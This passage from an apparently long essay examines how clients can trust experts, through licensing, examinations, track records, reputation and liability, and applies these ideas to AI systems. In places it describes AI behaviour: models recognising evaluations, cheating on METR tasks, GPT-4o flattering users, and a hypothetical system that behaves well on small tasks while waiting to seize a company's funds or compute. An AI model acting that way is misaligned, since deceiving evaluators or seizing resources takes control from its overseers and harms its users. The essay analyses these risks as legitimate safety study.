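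Left to herself, she would expect to gain 1 from the gasket and 2 from the radiator, so she would buy the radiator. If the mechanic chooses instead, using her payoffs, he will replace the radiator if it has failed. If the gasket has failed, he will expect a new one to bring her 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 4 = 4, more than the 2 from a radiator, so he will replace the gasket. She gains 2 if the radiator has failed and 6 if the gasket has, or 4 on average.

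Whatever repairs are available and whatever they cost, the car's owner cannot expect to do worse by relying on the mechanic than by choosing for herself. If wrongly fitting a gasket cost her 20 instead of 4, for example, the mechanic would be unsure enough to replace the radiator every time, and she would do exactly as well as if she had chosen herself.

A client can totally trust an expert without copying his probabilities. If she learns that he is 90% confident the radiator has failed, she can be certain it has, because he is that confident only when it has failed. Under an older principle called *Reflection*, she should be only 90% confident. But trusting his probability for each separate claim is not enough for total trust. Dorst and colleagues construct a case with three possibilities in which the client does this, yet the expert would always accept a bet on which she expects to lose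 0.26. Their definition of total trust therefore covers every quantity, not just the probability of each claim.

The theorem assumes that the mechanic chooses by the driver's payoffs, as he has so far. Suppose instead that he diagnoses just as well but wants her to lose. He will replace the gasket when the radiator has failed and the radiator when the gasket has failed, and she will lose 1 on average. She would still be right to trust his probabilities, so total trust establishes the expert's competence but not his goodwill. She could ask for his probabilities and choose for herself, but then she would be relying on him to report them honestly. Experts often propose the options as well, as Lane's surgeons did when they suggested using a tooth, and a hostile expert could leave out the best one.

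### Is checking easier than doing?

If the client could check the advice itself, she would not need to judge the expert's competence or goodwill. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), the AI researcher John Wentworth disputes that she often can, even though checking work seems easier than doing it. Alignment research is work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and some researchers hope to have AI systems do much of it.

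Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main obstacle. He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some transparent. An expert explains at length why nobody can draw them, but the client still concludes that it is possible in principle.

An ignorant client may ask for the wrong thing or misunderstand the answer. She may also hire a charlatan, since it takes some expertise to recognise an expert. Wentworth quotes the programmer Paul Graham's observation that people without good taste cannot identify a good designer from a portfolio. Worst of all, the client may not notice that anything has gone wrong, and then she cannot learn from the failure and try again. A cleverer expert would not make her less ignorant, so Wentworth recommends that clients learn more about the subject themselves. He thinks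 even a partial understanding helps.

Paulson, one of the essay's readers, replied that this argument proves far too much. People successfully outsource cognitive work all the time, and most office jobs consist of it. He argued that this works because it is very often easier to be confident that work is correct than to do it.

Wentworth answered that outsourcing usually succeeds for other reasons. Either the boss could have done the job herself, or the client is buying something standardised, such as a simple will. He noted that placebos easily fool patients, but that doctors have some idea when other doctors are getting things wrong. His uncle, who is in the septic business, paid for a custom app to track customers and got a mess.

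Another reader pointed out that the uncle could see the app was slow without knowing how to program. But he might well not have noticed if it had stored his customers' details insecurely. Paulson's claim holds up well when a bad job looks different from a good one. The Moon landing, for example, was very hard to engineer but easy to recognise. Wentworth's worry applies when the two look alike. Alignment research may be such a case, because an AI system with the wrong goals could behave well while people were testing it.

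A later review, published with Wentworth's essay, defends the principle that validating an idea is easier than generating it. The reviewer argues that if this were mostly false, someone who solved alignment would be no better at convincing others than someone who had failed. The reviewer also considers training an AI to explain its answers as helpfully as possible. But people could test the explanations only on questions they could judge, so they could not be sure the explanations would remain reliable on the questions they needed help with.

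### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the clearest case where checking is easier than doing. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Running the check takes no ingenuity, though finding the proof may take a great deal. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from its assumptions, even if the author is incompetent or dishonest. The reader still has to trust the checking software and make sure that the theorem stated in Lean is the one she cares about.

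In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI said the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

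On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others. A complete Lean proof could not have contained such an invalid step, because it would have failed the check.

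Readers had to rely on specialists for the results without a Lean version, and those specialists had hundreds of papers to get through. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). By contrast, when OpenAI released solutions to ten long-standing problems that August, it supplied complete Lean proofs for all of them (Quartz, 2026).

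Even when a Lean proof is complete, a reader still has to check what it proves. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen, of the University of Cambridge, found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes did not correspond to the paper published with it. Hansen believes that the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, but anyone who accepted the paper's argument because a computer had checked it was mistaken about what the computer had checked. Wentworth's ignorant client could make the same mistake, since she cannot read the Lean code to find out which theorem it proves. A successful check also does not show that a theorem is new or important.

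A mathematician could safely accept a theorem from a hostile AI system if the proof had been checked, but she would learn almost nothing about the system's goals from the proof.

### Advice that no computer can check

A proof in Lean could not have shown Gail Lane that she should have the tooth operation. Even if a logician had formalised her surgeons' reasoning, Lean could have checked only that their recommendation followed from their premises, not that the premises were true. Those premises would include how often the implants fail, how her eye was likely to heal, and how much risk she would accept for the chance to see. Clinical studies can support some of them, but only Lane could supply the last.

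A patient learns the result of an operation too late to help her decide whether to have it, and even then the result can mislead her about whether the advice was good. A needless operation may go well, and she never sees what would have happened if she had refused.

Strategic advice is often even harder to assess. A company that merges on an adviser's recommendation may learn ten years later that the merger lost money, but it cannot learn whether staying independent would have lost more. The adviser may also have handled too few similar cases for anyone to judge their record.

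Clients can check parts of advice they could not have predicted. A patient can ask a pharmacist to confirm a dose, and a company can ask an accountant to go through the figures in a merger plan. These checks catch honest mistakes and careless lies. But an adviser who knew which parts the client could check could get those right and mislead her in a forecast she had no way to test.

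## Licensing and examinations

A client who cannot test an adviser's forecasts may still be able to rely on someone else who has tested the adviser. *Screening* means sorting experts before clients rely on them. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman distinguished three official ways to screen experts. *Registration* requires practitioners to put their names on an official list. *Certification* means that a body vouches for practitioners who meet its standard, but others may still practise. *Licensing* makes it illegal to practise without approval.

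Around 1920, midwives in Georgia had to register but needed no licence. In the United States today, anyone may keep a company's books, but only people who meet a state's requirements may call themselves certified public accountants. Surgeons need a licence, and in some states so do people who shampoo hair in salons. Nearly 30% of American workers need one, according to Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020) in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*.

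### Why ban the worst practitioners?

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1963 that strict entry requirements for doctors reduce patients' uncertainty about the quality of the care they buy. In 1979, Hayne Leland modelled how a minimum standard could help even good practitioners.

Suppose a town has equal numbers of bad, decent and excellent dentists. Their treatment is worth $0, $60 and $90 to a patient, and they could earn $0, $45 and $70 in the same time doing other work. Patients cannot tell them apart, so they will pay no more than the average value, $50, and the excellent dentists leave. That lowers the average to $30, so the decent ones leave too, and only the bad ones remain. If the law bars the bad dentists, patients will pay up to $75, so the decent and excellent ones stay.

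Friedman objected that members of a profession usually control its licensing and gain by keeping others out. In the example, the excellent dentists could raise the standard until the decent ones failed, then charge $90, and some patients would go without a dentist. Friedman thought certification would inform patients just as well without taking away their choice. Here it would, as long as patients checked for the certificate, since they would pay up to $75 for a certified dentist and nothing for an uncertified one.

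### Midwives, 1900 to 1940

The best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from a study of American midwives. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) covers 1900 to 1940, when 22 states began to require midwives to have a licence. Most women then gave birth at home with one attendant, so it is easier to link the attendant's training to the mother's outcome than it would be in a modern hospital.

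The researchers compared the change in maternal deaths in states that introduced midwife licences with the change over the same years in states that did not. Licensing reduced deaths by 7–8%, or about 44 per 100,000 births, when the average was 648. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War. If licensing reduced deaths only among their clients, those deaths fell by about 18%.

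Maternal deaths fell in states that licensed midwives, but deaths from tetanus and from infections unrelated to childbirth did not. Those deaths should have fallen too if the states had also been improving hygiene in other ways. Maternal deaths were not already falling faster in those states before the laws passed.

It is less clear that examinations contributed much to the fall in deaths. In eight of the 18 states with data from before and after the change, a midwife could get her licence after basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. These laws still reduced deaths by about 5%, and states that required an examination did no better. States that required a diploma from a midwifery school seemed to do better, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure. Instruction often concentrated on cleanliness and on when to call a doctor, and deaths from childbed fever,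 an infection that attendants could carry on their hands, fell by about 8%. Licensing may therefore have worked largely by getting midwives to take basic instruction.

The politics fit Friedman's account. Doctors campaigned against midwives and blamed them for childbed fever, although studies at the time found higher death rates among mothers attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives, perhaps because doctors had harder cases. But the census does not show the shortage Friedman would have feared, as the number of women calling themselves midwives did not measurably fall. The census mostly left out the neighbours and grandmothers who helped at a birth or two a year, so nobody knows whether the total supply changed.

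### Plumbers and painters online

Farronato and colleagues found much less benefit from licensing in home repairs. They studied over a million requests that customers posted on an American website, where plumbers, painters and other professionals replied with quotes. A professional could upload a licence, and the site displayed a badge once it had verified the document, typically about six days later. The delay did not depend on who the professional was, so the researchers could isolate the badge's effect by comparing a professional's chances of being hired just before and just after it appeared.

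They found no significant change, whereas a professional's first customer review did raise his chances of being hired. In a separate survey of people who had recently bought such services, fewer than 1% put licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone. This is a problem for Friedman's preference for certification, because a certificate cannot replace a ban on unlicensed practice if customers ignore it. However, some customers may have ignored the badge because they assumed that everyone on the site had a licence.

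The researchers also compared states with stricter and looser rules for the same trade, scoring each set of rules by its fees, examinations, training and other requirements. An increase of one standard deviation in the score is roughly the difference between Oregon's rules for pest controllers, who must pass two exams and pay $206, and Rhode Island's for plumbers, who must also have five years' experience. An increase of that size was associated with 2.2% fewer quotes and 3.2% higher prices. For jobs likely to cost over $1,000, prices were about 21% higher. Under stricter rules, customers gave no better ratings and were no more likely to use the site again.

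Ratings reflect only what customers notice. Farronato and colleagues give the example of a roofer who ignores basic safety measures, which the customer may not discover until long after writing the review. Licensing might prevent such failures without raising ratings, and rare disasters might not appear in the data. Their results are therefore better evidence that strict licensing rules cost customers money than that the rules do no good.

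The two studies also differ in that the midwifery study compares some regulation with none, whereas the home-repair study compares stricter rules with looser ones. Anderson and colleagues note that earlier research on tightening existing rules mostly found little effect on health. For instance, US Air Force recruits from states with strict rules for dentists had no better teeth than other recruits. Plausibly, the first modest requirement provides most of the benefit, and further ones mainly raise prices.

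### Which examination scores predict complaints

Canadian doctors must pass a written examination and a practical one, in which examiners watch them deal with actors playing patients. In *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (2007), Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues followed 3,424 doctors who took the practical examination between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, the medical authorities had upheld 696 complaints against them.

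The table shows how much higher the rate of upheld complaints was for doctors who scored two standard deviations lower, which is about the gap between a doctor who outscored five-sixths of the others and one who outscored a sixth of them.

| Part of the examinations | Change in complaints |
|---|---|
| Clinical decisions (written) | +51% |
| Communication (practical) | +38% |
| Multiple choice (written) | +25% |
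| Problem solving (practical) | +2%, no clear effect |
| Taking a history and examining the patient (practical) | −2%, no clear effect |

The questions on clinical decisions were the most predictive, probably because their designers had picked the points in a case where doctors tend to make mistakes that harm patients. The practical test of problem solving predicted nothing, though an examiner could easily have expected it to do as well.

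Even the useful scores leave most complaints unexplained. If the quarter of doctors with the worst communication scores had received complaints at the same rate as the rest, total complaints would have fallen by only about 10%. The true relationship may be stronger, since the examiners judged communication on just three or four cases, which made the scores unreliable. But complaints are an imperfect measure of bad medicine, because patients seldom complain about a needless treatment that seemed to go well.

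### Setting an examination for an AI

Passing an examination justifies trust only if the examiners can recognise a right answer, the results predict how this kind of candidate will perform in practice, and candidates cannot behave well only while they are being examined.

Doctors can mark other doctors' answers, and they could also mark a superhuman AI's answers to questions they can answer themselves. That may be enough for a licence, which only certifies a minimum standard. A system that fails to recognise appendicitis, for example, should not be giving medical advice. But people would consult a superhuman system mainly when its advice was better than a doctor's, and an examiner who compared its answers with his own would mark the better ones wrong.

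Examiners can partly avoid this by using old cases whose outcomes are now known, such as scans of patients who later did or did not develop cancer. This works better for diagnosis than for treatment, because the records cannot show how a different treatment would have turned out.

A few dozen exam questions can predict how well doctors will perform in practice because, among people who have been through medical school, the ability to answer them tends to go with untested abilities. It is hard to tell which questions have this property, and Tamblyn and colleagues had to follow doctors for years to find out. An AI system acquired its abilities differently, so the same questions may not predict the same things about it.

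Andrew Bean and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a randomised study, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). Language models given medical scenarios directly named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. When members of the public worked through the same scenarios with the models' help, they named one in less than 35% of cases, no better than people who used any other sources they liked. Those models are now old, and newer ones may be better at getting the facts they need from users. Still, a licensing board that had seen only the first result would have greatly overestimated how useful the models were to the public.

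An AI system is easier to test on many cases than a person is. Tamblyn and colleagues estimate that a fair pass mark in communication would require 10 to 14 cases, which is expensive when the cases use actors and examiners. A board could test an AI system on thousands of written cases, and the result would apply to every copy of it. But the result might not apply to the next version, which the developer could release a week later, whereas a doctor's abilities do not usually change that quickly.

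### Behaving well for the examiner

The Canadian candidates knew that examiners were watching how they treated patients, and some still got very low marks for it, presumably because they could not do better. Knowing that they are being examined does little to distort a test of candidates' skill, because trying harder does not give them knowledge they lack. It matters much more when the examiner wants to know how a candidate will choose to behave, since a callous doctor may be able to act kindly for ten minutes.

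AI systems can sometimes tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed language models a mixture of records from tests and real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for human readers. A system that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, but good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the system could have recognised it. More capable systems will probably recognise tests more often.

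Cheating can make even a test of skill unreliable. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, in the time it would take a skilled person, before a model fails half the time. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored cheating. A licensing board could not have told from that range whether the model could do a month's work. The estimates also accounted only for the cheating METR had detected.

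Examiners can make tests harder to recognise. Researchers have sent undercover passengers to Athens taxi drivers, and a board could likewise mix test cases in with an AI system's real ones. The system would then have to behave well whenever it thought a case might be a test, but it might still misbehave whenever it was sure a case was real.

### Judging character

Licensing boards have long tried to judge character as well as skill. Texas required midwives to be of "good moral character". Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases, and set no examination. Reputation was probably the most informative of these criteria, because it depended on what a midwife had done before she had a reason to impress the board.

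Boards now commonly ask applicants about criminal convictions and take references. These checks can exclude people who have been caught doing something wrong, but boards learn little from them about why other applicants want to practise. The Canadian examinations were not designed to measure whether a doctor would recommend a needless operation for the fee. The Swiss dentists who recommended treatment to a patient who needed none had presumably passed their examinations.

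A board could not assume that an AI system has ordinary human motives, so it would have to find out what the system was trying to achieve. Boards do this part of the job worst, even with people. An AI system has no former neighbours or teachers to interview, and its developer, who knows it best, wants to sell it. Researchers may be able to learn something by inspecting the model's internals, which no medical board can do with a doctor.

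### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah approved a 12-month trial in which an AI system renews prescriptions, Deseret News (2026) reported. The system comes from the company Doctronic. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), it covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Doctors review its decisions for the first 250 patients, according to the same paper.

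Utah has temporarily relaxed its rules for the system under what it calls a regulatory mitigation agreement, without giving it a medical licence. The law firm Quarles, in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, asks whether "prescriber" in existing laws can cover an AI, and whether other states will insist on a live, licensed human. The arrangement most resembles a probationary period, similar to the one New York City introduced for midwives in 1907, when it began requiring them to attend 20 deliveries under a doctor's supervision.

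In the first five months of Utah's prescription refill pilot, Doctronic's AI system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the doctors worked with Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. Doctronic had earlier claimed that its system matched doctors 99% of the time, but that figure was for treatment plans rather than renewal recommendations.

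Agreement with doctors is a reasonable way to grade the system on this task. Utah describes the renewals as routine and based on guidelines, and a human has usually prescribed the drug already, so a doctor who disagrees with the system is probably worth listening to. But Gail Lane would have learned little from the same method about a system that recommended putting a tooth in her eye, if the doctors reviewing it had never heard of the operation.

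In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also considered whether to require that the system have access to the health records kept by the patient's regular doctor. It weighed the benefits against how much information American clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. That comparison suits a minimum standard, since a patient who would otherwise see a hurried doctor without her records may lose nothing by using a machine that also lacks them. But if she forgets to mention a drug that interacts with the one she wants renewed, the doctor and the machine could both make the same mistake.

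## Track records and reputation

Examiners see a doctor for a day or two, but her patients and colleagues can watch her work for decades. A long history of good work gives a new client two reasons to rely on an expert. It is evidence of what the expert is like. It is also an asset, because it brings in clients, and the expert may lose it by cheating. It helps to call the evidence a *record* and the asset a *reputation*, though people use both words loosely.

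An expert can have a good track record but no reason to protect their reputation, or the reverse. A surgeon operating on the day before he retires may have an excellent record and nothing to lose. A garage that opened last week has no record, but its owner has a lot to lose by cheating his first customer if he hopes to stay in business for thirty years.

### When future business keeps an expert honest

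In 1981, the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued that when no court will enforce sellers' promises, sellers stay honest because they expect to profit from customers who would leave if they felt cheated.

Suppose an expert earns a margin of m in each period for as long as clients trust him. If he cheats once, he gains an extra G, everyone finds out, and nobody hires him again. He values money that arrives next period at δ times the same money today. This *discount factor* is below 1 because he is impatient and might go out of business anyway. The future business he would lose is worth

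δm + δ²m + δ³m + … = δm / (1 − δ)

and he does better by staying honest as long as this is at least G. With a margin of 10 and a discount factor of 0.95, it comes to 9.5 / 0.05 = 190. So he will resist a one-off gain of 100, but not one of 200. For a less patient expert with a discount factor of 0.8, the limit is only 40.

The expert's profit margin matters as much as his patience. If competition drives the price down to cost, he loses no profit when clients leave, so Klein and Leffler concluded that clients must pay more than cost to keep him honest. This may be why sellers in one laboratory experiment cheated more when they competed on price. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer explain that low prices made a good reputation less valuable. Clients were also more willing to return to sellers who had undertreated them when sellers competed on price than when prices were fixed.

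The calculation also assumes another round always follows. Suppose everyone knows the expert will retire after round 16. He has no future business to protect in that round, so he will cheat, and clients who foresee this will stay away. But then he has nothing to protect in round 15 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Real careers seldom unravel like this. One reason is that a retiring dentist can sell her practice for more if it has a good name. Tadelis (2001), in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, shows that when owners can sell their firm's reputation, older owners have as much incentive to work hard as younger ones. Another reason is that clients may think there is some chance the expert is simply honest. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that even a small chance can be enough to prevent the unraveling, because a selfish player then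 gains by imitating an honest one until the end is near.

That is good for clients while it lasts, but a selfish expert then builds the same record as an honest one, so the record is a poor guide to the expert's goals.

A good record can also weaken an expert's incentive to work hard. Wolitzky's lecture notes *Reputation in Markets* (2024) describe a model by Bengt Holmström in which an expert works hard to convince the market of his ability. Each new result changes the market's opinion less than the one before, so the expert gains less from effort as clients get to know him better. For example, one failure after ten successful operations lowers a surgeon's success rate from 100% to 91%, but after a thousand it lowers the rate only to 99.9%. The incentive doesn't weaken in this way when a single disaster would prove that an expert was bad, because the experts with the best reputations then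 have the most to lose.

### When clients cannot tell good service from bad

The calculation so far assumes that clients always discover cheating. If they discover it only one time in ten, the expected loss of future business falls from 190 to 19, and if they never discover it, the loss is zero. A mechanic who cares about his reputation therefore has a reason not to undertreat drivers, because they would notice, but little reason not to overtreat them.

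Schneider (2012), in *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, tested this by taking a car to garages undercover. On some visits the driver claimed to be new in town and looking for a reliable garage, and on others the driver claimed to be about to leave town. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, more than half of the repairs were unnecessary, and the prospect of a regular customer had no detectable effect on unnecessary repairs. It did lower the average diagnosis fee by about 37%. Schneider's explanation is that customers can easily see the fee but not whether they needed the repair.

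Balafoutas and Kerschbamer find no systematic effect of reputation on fraud across the studies they review. In the 2011 laboratory experiment, however, reputation reduced overcharging when neither liability nor verifiability applied.

### "Bad Reputation"

Reputation can even make things worse. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a mechanic who wants exactly what his customers want and would serve them well if he had no future customers to think about.

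Each driver visits the mechanic at most once. Her car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only he can tell which. A good mechanic shares the driver's interests, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later drivers can see which repairs he has done, but not whether the cars needed them. Suppose the right repair is worth 10 to the driver and to a good mechanic, and the wrong one is worth -20 to each. A driver who stays away gets 0.

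At first, drivers are 99% sure that the mechanic is good. A good mechanic who works honestly replaces half the engines he sees, while a bad one replaces them all, so each consecutive replacement doubles the odds that he is bad. A driver will stay away if she thinks the chance that he is bad is above two-thirds, which happens after eight replacements in a row.

Now suppose a good mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row, and the eighth car does need a new engine. If he replaces it, he gains 10 and never works again. If he does a tune-up instead, he loses 20 but proves that he is good, because a bad mechanic never does tune-ups. With a discount factor of 0.95, steady future work at 10 a job is worth 190 to him, so he does the tune-up. The prospect of future business, which kept Klein and Leffler's seller honest, here gives a good mechanic a reason to do the wrong repair.

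The eighth driver can work out that a good mechanic will give her a tune-up whatever her car needs, and a bad one will give her a new engine. She expects to lose 5 either way, so she stays at home. Seven engines in a row are now enough to end a good mechanic's career, so he faces the same temptation after six, and the seventh driver stays at home too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier driver, back to the first, so nobody ever hires him.

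Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, worked out when this can happen. Clients must be free not to hire the expert, and anything he does that makes him worth hiring must sometimes look like the work of a bad expert. For example, a good mechanic has to replace some engines, but a bad mechanic replaces engines too. Telling drivers how earlier repairs turned out does not solve the problem unless the information is perfectly accurate. The problem disappears if enough mechanics do the right repair without considering their reputations. With the numbers above, a third would be enough.

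Hiding older history does not help much. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded and Fading Memory* (Sperisen, 2018) finds that drivers who see only recent repairs see either enough to bring the problem back or too little to learn anything useful. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses are avoidable when clients also have long-run objectives. But *Bad reputation due to incompetent expert* (2025) describes a market that can break down even with a long-lived client, when the client doubts the adviser's knowledge rather than his motives.

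People in laboratory experiments behave better than the theory suggests. Grosskopf and Sarin (2010), in *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, varied whether buyers could see a seller's past choices. Reputation seldom did harm, but it also did less good than theory predicts. Sellers who had to choose between protecting their reputation and looking after the other player usually looked after the other player. Most people seem reluctant to ruin one car to win later customers, as Ely and Välimäki's good mechanic would.

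### Surgeons' report cards

Some heart surgeons responded much as the model would predict. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish the death rates of coronary bypass patients by hospital and by surgeon. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could see signs of danger that the adjustment left out. They could therefore improve their figures by turning away patients who showed those signs.

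*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those two states with patients elsewhere, before and after the report cards came out. The report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals. But surgeons shifted bypass operations towards healthier patients, costs rose, and sicker patients had worse outcomes. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards harmed patients overall, at least in the short run.

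Publishing an expert's track record makes it more valuable to the expert, who then has a reason to manage it, and this makes the record worse evidence of skill. For example, a surgeon who turns away a dying patient improves his published results without becoming a better surgeon.

### Online ratings

Customers can still learn something from a record that measures the wrong thing. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, took laptops to 58 computer repair shops in Berlin. They had loosened the memory modules, a fault that a technician can see on opening the case and fix by pushing the modules back in. All 58 shops fixed it. Shops with below-median ratings charged an average of €59.52, compared with €43.48 at shops with better ratings.

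This is surprising for a credence good. The researchers analysed the reviews and found that ratings depended mostly on whether the staff were friendly and whether the computer worked afterwards. Although customers were rating what they could see, the shops they rated highly also treated them better in ways they could not see.

An earlier round of visits in other cities suggests that badly rated shops are dishonest, not just expensive. When customers offered a wrong diagnosis or named a price limit that was much too high, the badly rated shops took the most advantage of them.

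The sample was small, and the price gap in Berlin barely reached statistical significance. The ratings were useful only when they were genuine. Yelp, a review website, separates out reviews it considers unreliable. Among those reviews, more positive ones went with *higher* prices, perhaps because the shops had written some of them.

In these studies, records helped clients more than the experts' fear of losing business did. Schneider's mechanics were no more honest with customers who were likely to return. The Berlin ratings still helped to identify the cheaper shops, because friendliness and fair dealing happened to go together among people who run repair shops.

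### What an AI system's record can show

An AI system can build up a larger record in a week than a doctor can in a lifetime, because millions of people may consult it and its developer can log every answer. If it handles a million cases without a serious failure, and the next case comes from the same mix, the chance of a serious failure in that case is very probably below three in a million.

The record is much less useful if the next case is unlike the others. Imagine two systems that manage money for companies. One always serves its client. The other does so when buying stationery, but would empty the accounts if it ever controlled the whole treasury. If the second system can reliably tell the two situations apart, both will have the same record with stationery. A client who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance she has the dangerous one should still put the chance at 10% after a million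 flawless stationery orders.

A long track record helps more if the dangerous system sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose it mistakes one stationery order in 10,000 for the opportunity it is waiting for, and reveals itself. Its chance of getting through 100,000 orders undetected would be about 1 in 22,000, so a clean record of that length would be strong evidence that a system isn't dangerous in this way. But a more capable system would probably make fewer such mistakes.

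Hospitals deal with a similar problem by giving junior surgeons harder operations in stages, and developers could increase an AI system's responsibilities in the same way. This should expose a system that misbehaves at the first worthwhile opportunity, but a patient one would behave well at every stage until the gain was large enough. New responsibilities also put a system in situations its record doesn't cover. For example, a system that could only recommend payments has no record of what it does when it can make them.

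A human treasurer who has been honest with the petty cash for twenty years might still steal the pension fund. Employers rely on such records because people who are honest in small things tend to be honest in large ones. Long experience with people supports this, but employers have much less experience with AI systems. The connection between friendliness and honesty that made the Berlin ratings useful may not hold for AI, since a developer can train a system to be friendly without making it honest.

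In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their bad impulses. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that people who tried the new version before its release had seemed to like it. The model had kept its old name, and users who trusted it because of their experience the month before were relying on evidence about a system that behaved differently.

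### What an AI system has to lose

Reputation can restrain an AI system only if the system wants future business. A mechanic needs customers because he has rent to pay, but an AI system may not care whether anyone uses it. If it doesn't, the margin in Klein and Leffler's condition is zero, and the prospect of losing users does not deter it.

A system might value being used because use helps it achieve something else. The condition could still fail if one betrayal were worth more to the system than all its future business, for example if it could gain control of enough money and computers that it no longer needed clients. Developers also often announce when they will withdraw a model, so a system that cared only about its own continued use would know which round was its last.

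If developers tried to solve this by training systems to care about their ratings, the systems would have the same motive as Ely and Välimäki's mechanic, who does the wrong repair because it will look better to the next customer.

Developers do have reputations to lose. They sell to customers who can leave, and if one copy of a model betrayed its user, customers would have reason to distrust every other copy. A company's name can also outlast any single model, so a developer still has a reputation to protect after it withdraws one. Frequent new versions may strengthen the incentive to protect it. In a theoretical model that Wolitzky describes, a firm keeps working hard only if customers think its quality may have changed without their noticing. Otherwise, its reputation eventually becomes so secure that the firm has too little reason to keep working hard.

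Like Schneider's mechanics, though, developers have more reason to fix flaws that customers can see than hidden ones. Even a developer that badly wanted to protect its reputation could release a system that would act against its users' interests, if it couldn't find out what the system's goals were.

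## Liability

*Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm, so it can restrain experts who don't care about repeat business. A driver who never plans to return to a garage can still sue the owner if the new brakes fail. Sellers in the laboratory markets for credence goods could not break the liability rule, but outside the laboratory an injured client has to notice the harm, find a lawyer and persuade a court.

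### How courts judge experts

A client who sues for *professional negligence* usually has to prove four things: that the expert owed her a duty of care, that he breached it by working less carefully or skilfully than a competent member of his profession would have, that the breach caused her harm, and that the harm is a kind that courts award money for.

An expert who was clearly careless may still not be liable if the carelessness did not cause the harm. In a 1968 English case, a night watchman who had drunk tea containing arsenic went to a hospital, where the doctor on duty sent him home without seeing him. He died within hours. The judge found the doctor negligent but the hospital not liable, because treatment would have come too late to save him.

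To decide whether there was a breach, a judge needs to know how a competent expert would have acted, and generally has to ask other experts. John Bolam fractured his pelvis during electroconvulsive therapy in 1954. His doctor had not given him a muscle relaxant or held him down. At the trial in 1957, doctors disagreed about whether relaxants were worth their risks. The jury found against Bolam after the judge told them that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts, even if others reject it.

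English judges can now reject an expert opinion that has no logical basis, though they seldom do. American courts usually require expert testimony in malpractice cases, except for mistakes that anyone can recognise, such as leaving a sponge inside a patient.

A client therefore needs a peer who is able and willing to testify. Many American courts once required the expert to come from the same area, and patients struggled to find a doctor who would testify against another local doctor. If Gail Lane had sued over her tooth operation, she would probably have needed an expert from abroad, since her surgeons were the first to perform it in Canada.

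### How often negligence leads to a claim

The Harvard Medical Practice Study measured how often injured patients sue, using 30,121 records of 1984 stays at 51 New York hospitals. According to *Incidence of adverse events and negligence in hospitalized patients*, medical care injured the patient in 3.7% of stays, and 27.6% of those injuries were due to negligence, or about one negligent injury per hundred stays.

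Localio, Lawthers and colleagues (1991), in *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence*, matched the records with malpractice claims. They estimated 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims across the state, or 7.6 injuries for each claim. But most of the claims in their sample came from patients who the reviewers did not think had been injured by negligence. Only about 1.5% of the patients with negligent injuries had made a claim.

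The Doctors Company, which insures doctors against such claims, emphasises the other mistake. Its *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate* notes that the reviewers found no medical injury in 26 of the 51 claims, and an injury due to malpractice in only nine.

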